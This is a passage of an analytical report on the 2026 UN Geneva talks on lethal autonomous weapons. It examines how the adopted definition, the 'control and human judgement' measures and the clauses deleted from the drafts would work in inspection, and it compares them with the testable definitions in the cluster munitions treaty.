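The proposal of 31 August also removed the word "can", so that the components would "operate together to" identify, select and engage. Ireland argued that "to" could refer to what the designers intended rather than to what the system might do. Britain, Russia, the United States and Pakistan wanted "can" back, while Israel and Greece preferred "to".

India and Israel had already suggested "designed to", and China went further and proposed "designed primarily to cause death to persons". China gave the example of a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill somebody. A test based purely on capability could classify such a device as a lethal autonomous weapon. Norway objected that intent is hard to prove and that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which armies then use for various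 purposes. In den Bosch recalled the 88-millimetre gun, which was built to shoot down aircraft but proved extremely good at destroying tanks.

The adopted wording, "is capable of", settles this dispute. Before the adoption, in den Bosch said for the record that the characterization does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on these. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

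This test is stricter than the Pentagon's, under which the Altius drone can count as semi-autonomous because of how the department intends to use it. Under the main sentence of paragraph 25, that intention makes no difference. An inspector with access to the machine and its software can test what it is capable of, but would have to judge the owner's intention mostly from the owner's own documents.

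### Loss of life

The group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons, and delegations disagreed about whether the definition had to mention killing. Russia argued that without such a condition the text would cover attacks that damaged only infrastructure, which in its view went beyond the mandate. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea wanted the words "with lethal force". Austria, Switzerland, Panama and others answered that the law of armed conflict does not classify weapons by lethality, since it also protects civilians from injury and their property from destruction. Panama's delegate asked whether an autonomous weapon would no longer count if a civilian lost a limb to it but survived.

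Norway also pointed out that if the definition requires a death, nobody can tell whether a weapon qualifies until it has been fired and its effects are known. Exporters and weapons inspectors could not use such a definition.

In den Bosch told Panama that he needed "with lethal force" for consensus in the room, and that sub-paragraph B protected Panama's position. Under that week's versions of the sub-paragraph, a lethal autonomous weapon still counted as one even when used only to injure people or destroy objects. Switzerland offered "with force" as a compromise, and Brazil offered "physical force". The revised report that in den Bosch circulated on 3 September still left the paragraph open, and he asked delegations not to touch it for the moment, according to that day's transcript (United Nations, 2026).

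The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", is closer to Russia's suggestion of "lethal consequences" than to "lethal force". On its own, it has the defect Norway described, but the words "is capable of" fix it. In den Bosch recorded that these words apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, so to meet the definition a weapon only has to be able to kill. He also recorded that the main sentence and sub-paragraph B form a single package, so that every use of such a weapon is included.

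Together the two provisions cover nearly anything that carries explosives. They do not cover a system that cannot kill, such as one that only jams radios. Belgium had worried that cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons would be left out in this way, and some of them probably are.

### Which targets a person has chosen

Sub-paragraph A specifies when a human choice excludes a weapon from the definition. Under its first sentence, a system remains within the definition even if a person has chosen "a set of potential targets" or their characteristics, by programming or otherwise. Without this sentence, every manufacturer could claim that a person had chosen the targets, since somebody always writes the software. Under the second, a system is excluded when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. This was meant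 to exclude ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, which find their own way to a target that somebody has picked.

The word "group" creates a loophole. Pakistan's delegation pointed out that armies usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks of this model" counts as a group, an officer can name the model, release a weapon over a wide area for a long time and leave everything else to the machine. The second sentence would then undo the first. Pakistan called this kind of munition the paradigm case for the talks, yet the definition would not cover it.

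In August, in den Bosch proposed inserting "specific" before "group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets". A commander who orders an attack on a convoy of ten tanks has determined a specific group of targets, but has determined a group of specific targets only if they picked out each tank. If an ambulance later joins the convoy, a weapon ordered to attack the group might treat it as part of the group, while a weapon ordered to attack the ten chosen tanks should not. Bangladesh supported the ICRC's wording, arguing that human control should extend to the individual targets.

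In den Bosch answered that if every member is an individual target, the word "group" is redundant, and the text might as well refer to "the specific target or targets". Pakistan and Mexico would have been happy with that wording. He nevertheless kept "specific group of targets", and on 4 September he recorded that it refers to a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system itself decides which objects within a category or class to attack, the first sentence applies and the system stays within the definition.

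The chair's oral statement answers Pakistan's objection, and no delegation disputed it before the meeting ended. But the statement is not part of the paragraph, so a government that adopts only the paragraph's wording in its own rules could still call every tank in a province a specific group.

Some cases remain unclear even with the statement. On 1 September Norway had used examples to explain how it understood the proposed text (United Nations, 2026). In Norway's reading, one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy moving down a particular road is a specific group, because its members are together in space and time. Three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are neither, so a weapon sent after all three would stay in the definition. The chair's later explanation does not require the members of a group to be together, so an officer who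 listed the three fighters could say that he had determined the group himself. Norway had described the relation between the two sentences as "constructive ambiguity" that states could sort out in later work.

### A choice that goes stale

Brazil objected to the second sentence for a different reason. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile reaches its target soon after launch, so the person who fires it knows roughly what will be there when it hits. A loitering munition can be directed at an equally specific target and then search for hours or days. By the time it attacks, the target may have moved into a village. Brazil considered the problems of such a weapon "effectively indistinguishable" from those of autonomy. Ireland called the sentence a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels.

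A little geometry shows how quickly this happens. A vehicle that drives at speed *v* can be anywhere within a distance *v* × *t* of its last known position after a time *t*, which is an area of up to

π × (*v* × *t*)².

At 50 kilometres an hour, the area that could contain the vehicle is about 2 square kilometres after one minute and almost 8,000 after an hour, because it grows with the square of the time. Roads and hills reduce both figures, but the operator's original look at the vehicle's surroundings is soon of little use. Even if the target stays still, civilians may come and go around it.

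Brazil therefore proposed that personnel should have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement" as well as the target. In den Bosch tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", which Pakistan liked but almost nobody else did. Britain and Singapore pointed out that people who launch missiles or torpedoes don't know the exact moment of impact either. Türkiye added that a weapon would now have to pass two tests to fall outside the definition, so fire-and-forget weapons would be included. China made a similar point about weapons that go off only when something triggers them, which have existed since the First World War.

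Several delegations proposed changes to the wording. Britain preferred "circumstances" to "moment", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Singapore thought that people can only anticipate circumstances, not determine them in advance, and proposed that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". Brazil rejected this because a weapon could then fall outside the definition even if its operators had no idea what it would encounter. Israel held that the essential question was who determines the target, since a person who determines the target has already made the critical judgment.

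Israel's argument works well for a missile that arrives within a minute but is weak for a munition that arrives the next morning, because the legality of an attack depends on who is near the target at the time as well as on what the target is. Singapore and India had a better reply, that limits on duration and area belong later in the text, among the measures on what people must do when they use such weapons. But those measures apply only to weapons that meet the definition, so they don't cover a munition that the second sentence excludes, though the ordinary law of armed conflict still does.

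A time limit would have been more precise than any of these proposals. For example, the exclusion could have applied only if the weapon struck within a fixed number of minutes after a person last observed the target. States would have disagreed about the number, but once it was fixed, two reviewers with the flight log could have reached the same verdict. The understanding that in den Bosch recorded on the last evening concerns who determines a group of targets but does not mention time or circumstances.

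### The four weapons under paragraph 25

W2, the Harpy, is the easiest to classify. Its crew can launch it without knowing where the enemy radar is, so they have determined only the characteristics of a target, and the first sentence of sub-paragraph A keeps it within the definition. The Harpy attacks equipment, but its warhead can kill the people operating the radar, which is enough to satisfy the definition's main sentence. A crew that sent the same munition against one radar at a known site would have chosen a specific target. Brazil and Israel disagreed about whether that choice excludes the munition from the definition even after it has circled for several hours.

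W1, the Phalanx gun, also meets the definition. The crew switches it on and can switch it off, but if they only watch while it fires, they have neither intervened nor determined which missile it will shoot at. The gun can also kill, since it can fire at boats and helicopters. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, exempts such guns from senior review when they defend a ship against missiles. Czechia warned against automatically including air defences of this kind. Norway saw no harm in including them, because the definition imposes no duties and such guns raise no particular concerns about human control.

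W3 falls outside the definition as long as it pursues the vehicle its pilot clicked on, because the pilot carries out the attack and has determined a specific target. If it loses that vehicle and looks for another, it falls inside. The definition's main sentence concerns what a machine can do, but the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack, so the same drone's status can change between attacks. That is workable for a rule about using weapons but awkward for one about making or selling them, because nobody has planned an attack at that point. A regulator would presumably have to go by capability alone.

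W4 seems to fall outside the definition, because an officer selects each target and orders the strike. France's delegation described the general principle that the text does not cover a system if a human does the targeting instead. The text sets no minimum time for the human's decision, so 20 seconds of attention count as much as 20 minutes. But the capability test is hardest to apply to W4. If the software is connected to armed drones and could pass them targets directly, the combination may be capable of attacking without the officer, even though the officer is always there.

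### How far the definition reaches

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari compares a missile launcher with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The missile cannot be fired without the launcher, but the battery can do without the data, even if it is useful. The phrase "functionally integrated" covered the launcher but not the weather station, while "operating together" may cover both. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which machines make up the autonomous weapon.

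The word "capable" widens this further. Sari argues that, read literally, it may include sensors and computers simply because they could contribute to an attack. Some of them might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. He finds it unclear whether the drafters intended this. Australia had said during the talks that it did not understand the text to be aimed at decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon. India worried about civilian technology, since most of the components have peaceful uses.

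The wording partly addresses this concern. The combination as a whole must be able to identify, select and engage a target, and it must include a weapon, so a radar or a weather station is not an autonomous weapon by itself. But the text gives no way to decide where a network ends, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about W4 and still disagree about whether it is office software or part of a weapon.

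Supporters of a broad definition accept some of this drawback. Pakistan stressed that paragraph 25 forbids nothing and that legal consequences come only from the prohibitions and rules elsewhere in the text. France made the same point and wanted the definition to be broad and neutral about technology. Norway added that negotiators can narrow a broad definition later but would find it hard to widen a narrow one.

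These are good reasons at an early stage, provided that negotiators later write different rules for different weapons. If they don't, a broad definition can lead to weak rules. A state that knows its ships' guns are covered will resist any strict duty for the whole category, and may accept only duties it already meets. The Pentagon's directive avoids this by defining autonomous weapons broadly and then listing the ones that need no senior review. The Geneva text has no such list, though sub-paragraph C leaves room for states to exclude certain types of systems in future.

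### A provisional agreement

Paragraph 25 improves considerably on the definitions of 2018. It leaves out China's requirements that a weapon be unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to learn, and Britain's requirement that it be capable of understanding. China, Britain, Russia and the United States all joined the consensus on this wording, so anyone who claims that the Harpy is not an autonomous weapon now has to argue against a text those governments accepted.

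The delegations let the characterization through on the understanding that they could change it. In den Bosch repeatedly called it a working characterization, and sub-paragraph C makes it "without prejudice" to future understandings and modifications. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it regarded paragraph 25 as merely descriptive and that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. A few days later, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions on these weapons, according to a United Nations transcript of the next round of meetings. Austria complained on the same occasion that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all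 the progress made but was sufficient for starting negotiations. The group left the decision on whether to start them to the Review Conference in November 2026.

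## The Geneva talks: defining human judgement and control

Paragraph 25 only describes an autonomous weapon. Later paragraphs of the report cover what people must do when they use one, and their central phrase is "control and human judgement". Diplomats and campaigners had argued over versions of that phrase for thirteen years and were still disputing its word order in the last week of talks.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

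The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper criticising the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. The group wanted people to have such control over each individual attack. In a later briefing for the Geneva talks, it based the phrase on two premises. The first was that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control. The second was that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the attack. "Human control" would have been enough for the first premise, but the group added "meaningful" to cover the second.

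The United States preferred "judgment", the word in the Pentagon's directive. In a 2018 working paper, its delegation argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if all he did was reflexively approve the strikes it recommended. The United States therefore did not think more control over the machine would guarantee better decisions. Campaigners also worried about reflexive approval but disagreed about the remedy, because they feared that a commander or designer could exercise "judgment" long before the attack, leaving nobody able to stop the weapon.

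The guiding principles of 2019 used the term "human-machine interaction", which avoided a choice between "judgement" and "control". In den Bosch, the chair, later combined the two. Under the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. "Context-appropriate" serves the same purpose as "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive and is just as open to interpretation. The chair's background paper on the phrase appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). Even with that paper, delegations were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

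Pakistan gave the most useful definitions of judgement and control at that session. In its view, judgement means determining whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all feasible steps to reduce that harm. Control means being able to act on those conclusions by starting or stopping an attack, or changing its target or method. This account comes from *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21 that compares the June draft with the final report.

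The same article describes the dispute over word order. The June draft had "human judgement and control". The United States and others wanted "control and human judgement", in which "human" no longer describes "control". Portugal, Pakistan and others feared that "control" could then include control by a machine alone. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to link "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred the old order but, according to a United Nations transcript, told the meeting it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

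The new order prevailed. If Greece was right about the surrounding text, the change makes little legal difference, but then it is hard to see why its supporters insisted on it. A possible reason appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting a few days later. Russia's delegate said that human control is important for complying with the law and that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves.

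### What an inspector could check

Control is easier to audit than judgement, because giving an order or switching off a machine can leave a record. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a research paper for a member of the German parliament, lists five criteria for effective human control: understanding the system, predictability, monitoring and the ability to step in, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. Engineers can test whether an operator's stop command works, but it is harder to establish whether the operator understood the system, although an exam would help.

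The December draft listed five measures through which states "should" ensure judgement and control. It did not specify what evidence would show compliance with any of them, but suitable records are not hard to imagine.

Under the first, the weapon operates under "a responsible chain of command and control", and a human assesses the legal obligations. An inspector would want the legal assessment and a signed, timed order that names the officer responsible. These show who decided and when, but not whether the assessment was any good. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign against these weapons, insisted that such chains must always consist of humans.

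Under the second measure, which contains most of the quantifiable limits, those responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. A mission file could state all four limits before launch, and an inspector could compare it with the flight log. Two inspectors would nearly always agree on whether the weapon had stayed within its limits, but they might well disagree on whether the limits were tight enough, because the draft contained no maximum. For example, an order could allow up to 500 attacks on any military vehicle within 10,000 square kilometres over 30 days and still include all four limits.

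Under the third, the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. The record for this is a log of every change, with the name of the person who approved it, and a digital fingerprint of the software taken before launch. The word "significantly" still needs a definition. By 3 September the chair had dropped "substantially" from one of the control measures as unhelpfully ambiguous and was using "material" throughout, according to the United Nations' transcript of that day's meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" is hardly more exact, but a list of parameters that the software may never change would be.

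The fourth measure requires that operators be able to switch the weapon off "in a timely manner", that the weapon destroy or disable itself, or both. Test reports could give the number of shutdown attempts and failures, and the seconds between command and shutdown, including under jamming. W3, the drone that keeps flying after losing its radio link, would need a built-in timer or self-destruct mechanism to satisfy the measure, because its pilot cannot call it off once the enemy jams it.

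The fifth would have kept the weapon within a defined perimeter and restricted its use to military objects. Position data would show compliance with the perimeter, and a list of permitted target types would show compliance with the target restriction.

All of these records are hard to preserve because a Harpy or an attack drone destroys itself and whatever it has stored when it hits. An army that wants to prove compliance has to keep the mission file at the launch site and have the weapon transmit its log in flight, but the weapon can't transmit while the enemy is jamming it. The inspector may then have a complete record of what the weapon was permitted to do but almost no record of what it did.

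### From the December draft to the adopted report

Most of the substantive paragraphs became narrower between December and September. The table follows the order of the December draft. The right-hand column combines the comparison by 한겨레21, a summary by Human Rights Watch, statements by the chair and Türkiye, and the ICRC's comments on the July draft.

| December 2025 draft | What became of it by September 2026 |
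|---|---|
| III.1: ban on using weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Restrictions on such weapons remain |
| III.2: ban on use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" | Gone |
| III.4: states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply | Gone |
| III.6: "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to comply with international law, "in particular IHL" | "Control and human judgement", to comply with the law of armed conflict |
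| III.7A: responsible chain of command, with "due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference to ethics gone |
| III.7B: limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Limit on number of engagements gone |
| III.7C: no significant change of mission parameters without a human | Gone, according to 한겨레21; Türkiye still referred to such a paragraph on the last day |
| III.7D: deactivation or self-destruction | Still under discussion in the last week; Human Rights Watch urged the group to keep it |
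| III.7E: defined perimeter and military objects only | Gone by July |
| III.8: the rules "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" | References to design and development gone |
| IV.1: legal reviews of new weapons | Remains, with allowance for each state's own obligations |
| IV.2: fresh review after significant modifications | Gone |

The entry on mission parameters is uncertain because the sources conflict. 한겨레21 lists the clause among the deletions, but a few hours before the adoption Türkiye said it understood that "paragraph 36D" did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised. Either the group removed the clause that evening or it kept a version that the magazine did not consider equivalent.

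Objections like those to paragraph III.2 led to the deletions. Israel argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not require states to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. It added that surprises are common in battle. The United States considered the paragraph redundant because another already limited these weapons to lawful uses. Austria could not understand the objections, since the paragraph had long been in the draft uncontested. Panama agreed with Spain and others who complained about requests to delete so much after three years of talks.

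The paragraph applied only where IHL already required effects to be anticipated and limited, so it could not have demanded more than the law does, although Israel is right that no commander can foresee everything. The American objection is more consistent, but accepting it would mean removing most of the document, which largely repeats existing law on purpose.

The chair removed III.4, on making and transferring weapons. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to cover transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted.

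The June draft added to the December draft that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how these weapons operate. The later deletion of this provision, however, was the most damaging one for enforcement. Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that terms such as "traceability" were unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions already familiar in AI and robotics, such as traceability as the recording, preserving and reconstructing of a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks, and Mexico, in another United Nations transcript, described such qualities as the foundation of meaningful human control.

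None of the four words appears in the final report. The objection that they were vague was partly reasonable for "explainability", on which engineers themselves disagree. It was much weaker for "traceability" once that had been defined, because the definition amounts to a duty to keep logs. Without it, the report contains measures on control but no general duty to preserve the evidence others would need to check them. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the talks, told 한겨레21 that it would now be harder to trace what had gone wrong after an accident.

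### What "must" and "should" do

In diplomatic drafting, "shall" and "must" usually signal an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The group's report is not a treaty, so even "must" creates no obligation by itself, but later negotiators may copy the report's verbs.

The December draft used strong verbs mainly where the law was already settled, and with few exceptions its more specific clauses had weaker verbs. Attacking civilians was "prohibited", and states "must" ensure accountability "in accordance with their obligations under IHL". The limits on duration, area and number of engagements would have added to existing law, but the draft used only "should" for them. The list of measures was also open-ended, so a state could choose others and still claim to have ensured control.

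In January, Human Rights Watch (2026) had raised a related problem with the section on testing, training and legal reviews, which listed what states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". It wanted those words deleted, partly because legal reviews are a legal obligation for many states and partly because the phrase gave the section less weight than the rest of the text.

Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate explained how the country would read the text, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegate said that the paragraphs with "must" only reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only as far as it has those obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the detailed rules on attacks. The delegate added that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards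 beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate also said that nothing in the report obliges states to share source code or training data.

The chair promised to put the statement on the record. Nobody asked to respond, but that does not make the Turkish reading binding on the other 127 parties. It is still a plausible reading of the text, and a convenient one for any government that does not want to change how its army fights. If the strong clauses repeat existing law and the specific clauses are recommendations, such a government could join the consensus without making any changes.

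### The two limits the ICRC proposed

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the July draft as a basis for a treaty but proposed two additions so that it would "not merely restate the provisions of IHL".

The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data that causes the weapon to attack. The ICRC gave three reasons. It could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful killings, because the law protects wounded and surrendering fighters as well as civilians. Police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows these forces to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals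 could also acquire or modify the weapons.

The second would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that learned to attack the bus while it carried soldiers may later hit commuters, whereas a tank remains a military objective. The December draft's restriction to military objects had served this purpose, and the ICRC wanted it back.

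Both proposals are much closer to specifications than "control and human judgement" is. An inspector could read the list of target types in the software and see whether it included people or buses, without having to work out what anyone was thinking. Harpy would pass because it looks for radars, even though its warhead may kill their crews. The drone that aimed at propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would fail if its target list included them. Vehicles would be harder to classify. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted on is arguably military only by use, and a profile for "moving cars" could be said to represent either the cars or the people inside them.

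The proposals would also remove options that the law of armed conflict now permits. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and so is a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. A government that expects to face masses of infantry, or to fight with weapons that have lost contact with their operators, will regard the first ban especially as a serious sacrifice. The ICRC's argument depends on machines being unable to recognise surrender or injury reliably, and a defender of the weapons could answer that frightened soldiers are unreliable at it too. That is a reason to test the machines, but nobody has published tests under battlefield conditions that would settle the matter. The adopted report contains no ban on targeting people.

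### Twenty seconds and a click

W4, the software whose suggested targets an officer approves, probably falls outside paragraph 25, so the report's control measures would not apply to it. It is still a good test of the phrase because a human is always present.

By Pakistan's definitions, the officer has control because he can refuse the strike or choose another weapon. Whether he exercises judgement is more doubtful, since 20 seconds gives him an average of less than seven seconds for each of Pakistan's three questions. That could be enough if he is confirming work that colleagues have spent hours on, but he might also be the first person to look at the target. The software would record his click the same way in both cases.

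Experiments suggest that people often rely too heavily on a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the results cannot show how often a targeting officer would defer to a machine. They suggest that a short introductory course, which an army might count as "training", could increase automation bias.

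Some evidence also comes from real weapons. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, examines the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen. The paper contrasts the US Army's greater trust in Patriot's automation with the Navy's use of the Aegis system, whose crews stay more closely involved. Deference to machines therefore seems to depend partly on training and organisation, which a rule could address.

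+972 Magazine's 2024 investigation of Lavender's use in Gaza reported that officers mainly used their 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. It also reported that an internal check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. These accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did.

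An auditor with the logs could get further than either account. Suppose that a fraction *e* of a system's suggestions is wrong, that the errors are independent, and that an officer approves *n* suggestions in a row. The probability that all of them were right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With the reported error rate of 10%, the chance that 50 approvals include no mistake is about 0.5%. An officer who has approved 50 files without rejecting any has therefore almost certainly approved a mistake. The auditor could also check how long each file stayed open and which material the officer viewed, or insert known errors and count how many the officer catches. These checks could show that somebody did not exercise judgement, which is enough to enforce a prohibition, but they could not prove that somebody did so on a particular target. The Geneva text does not require armies to collect such data.

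### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference, a meeting of all the treaty's parties, opened in Geneva in mid-November. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. A group of seven states, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Halfway through the week, the campaigners at Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 18 November the ICRC urged governments to preserve "meaningful human control" in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), although the experts had settled on different wording in their report.

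The attempt failed shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session did not overcome Russia's objections. Russia had opposed new restrictions in September, arguing that existing law fully covers these weapons and that they could make war less harmful to civilians. The German parliamentary paper, finished two weeks before the conference was due to vote, had already described a binding protocol as unlikely because the United States also opposed one.

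Bot Mutiny reports that the parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the expert group is to recommend whether it should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

"Elaborate" commits governments to work on a text, but not to finish it or be bound by it. The consensus rule applies to both the result and the recommendation on its legal force. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, also told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and Stop Killer Robots complained at the time that the mandate was ambiguous. An "instrument" is somewhat more definite than "possible measures", and the group now has an agreed report to start from. But the states that removed the checkable clauses in September will have the same veto in 2028.

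Human control also came up that month in Shenzhen, where Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but more specific agreement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers every military decision but requires only that humans be "involved", a requirement that an officer could meet by approving a target after 20 seconds.

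## Earlier weapons treaties with testable definitions

"Control and human judgement" gives an inspector little to measure, but diplomats have written more exact bans on other weapons. The treaty on cluster munitions defines the forbidden weapon by physical thresholds, the one on landmines by what triggers it, the one on blinding lasers by what its designers meant it to do, and the one on chemical weapons by what its owner means to do with it.

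### Thresholds: cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and can kill people years later. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all five of its criteria.

The CBU-105, an American bomb built to destroy columns of tanks, comes close to passing the tests. According to the arms specialist N.R. Jenzen-Jones, it holds ten 29-kilogram canisters, each carrying four disc-shaped warheads called Skeets that weigh 3.4 kilograms apiece. A Skeet uses infrared and laser sensors to look for a vehicle. If it finds none, it detonates at a preset time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*.

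The treaty defines an explosive submunition as one that works by detonating an explosive charge, so the bomb's submunitions are the Skeets rather than the canisters. If the canisters counted as the submunitions, as a manufacturer's lawyer might argue, the bomb would fall outside the definition, because they weigh 29 kilograms and the limit is 20.

| Test in Article 2(2)(c) | CBU-105 | Result |
|---|---|---|
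| Fewer than ten submunitions | 10 × 4 = 40 | Fails |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 3.4 kg | Fails |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Infrared and laser sensors | Passes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Detonates at a preset time | Probably passes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out | Not visible from outside | Needs the technical drawings |

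A weapon that fails any one of the exemption criteria in the Convention on Cluster Munitions is banned, so a reviewer who finds too many submunitions, or submunitions that are too light, does not need the design drawings. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two submunitions and does not count as a cluster munition under the treaty, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. Switzerland, which bought the shell in 2001, is a party to the treaty.

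The last two tests require a safety mechanism but don't limit how often it can fail. In Yemen, researchers found CBU-105 canisters with unexploded Skeets still attached. The drafters could have set a maximum failure rate instead, as the Pentagon did in 2008 with a limit of 1%. But checking a failure rate that low takes many firings. If 1% of submunitions are duds, the chance of seeing none in *n* firings is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 300 firings. Even then, the result applies only to conditions on the test range, and submunitions fail more often in mud or soft sand.

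The third test requires an exempt weapon's submunitions to find their own targets, which looks odd in light of the Geneva talks. In 2008 the drafters saw this requirement as protection for civilians, since a submunition that homes in on a tank does less damage than one that explodes wherever it lands. Yet a SMArt shell fired at an area where the gunners merely expect tanks would probably be a lethal autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. Its submunitions search only while they fall, but the treaty doesn't limit how long a submunition may search. A missile that released nine five-kilogram drones, each able to search for one vehicle for an hour, could therefore pass all five tests.

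The treaty provides for no inspectors, and governments do most of the official checking themselves. Each party reports its stocks and their destruction to the UN every year by 30 April. If another party doubts a report, it can request an explanation, which is due within 28 days, and then take the matter to a meeting of all parties, which may suggest ways to resolve it. Campaigners add to these checks with an annual monitoring report, to which Human Rights Watch contributes. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since the treaty's adoption.

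The best-known loophole in the Convention on Cluster Munitions concerns the word "assist". Parties may not assist anyone in a prohibited activity, but Article 21 lets them conduct military operations with countries that have not joined. In 2024 a German television programme reported that American cluster munitions had crossed Germany, a party, on their way to Ukraine. The charity Humanity & Inclusion thought this could amount to assistance. The shells were clearly cluster munitions, so the only question was whether letting them through counted as assistance.

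### Trigger: landmines

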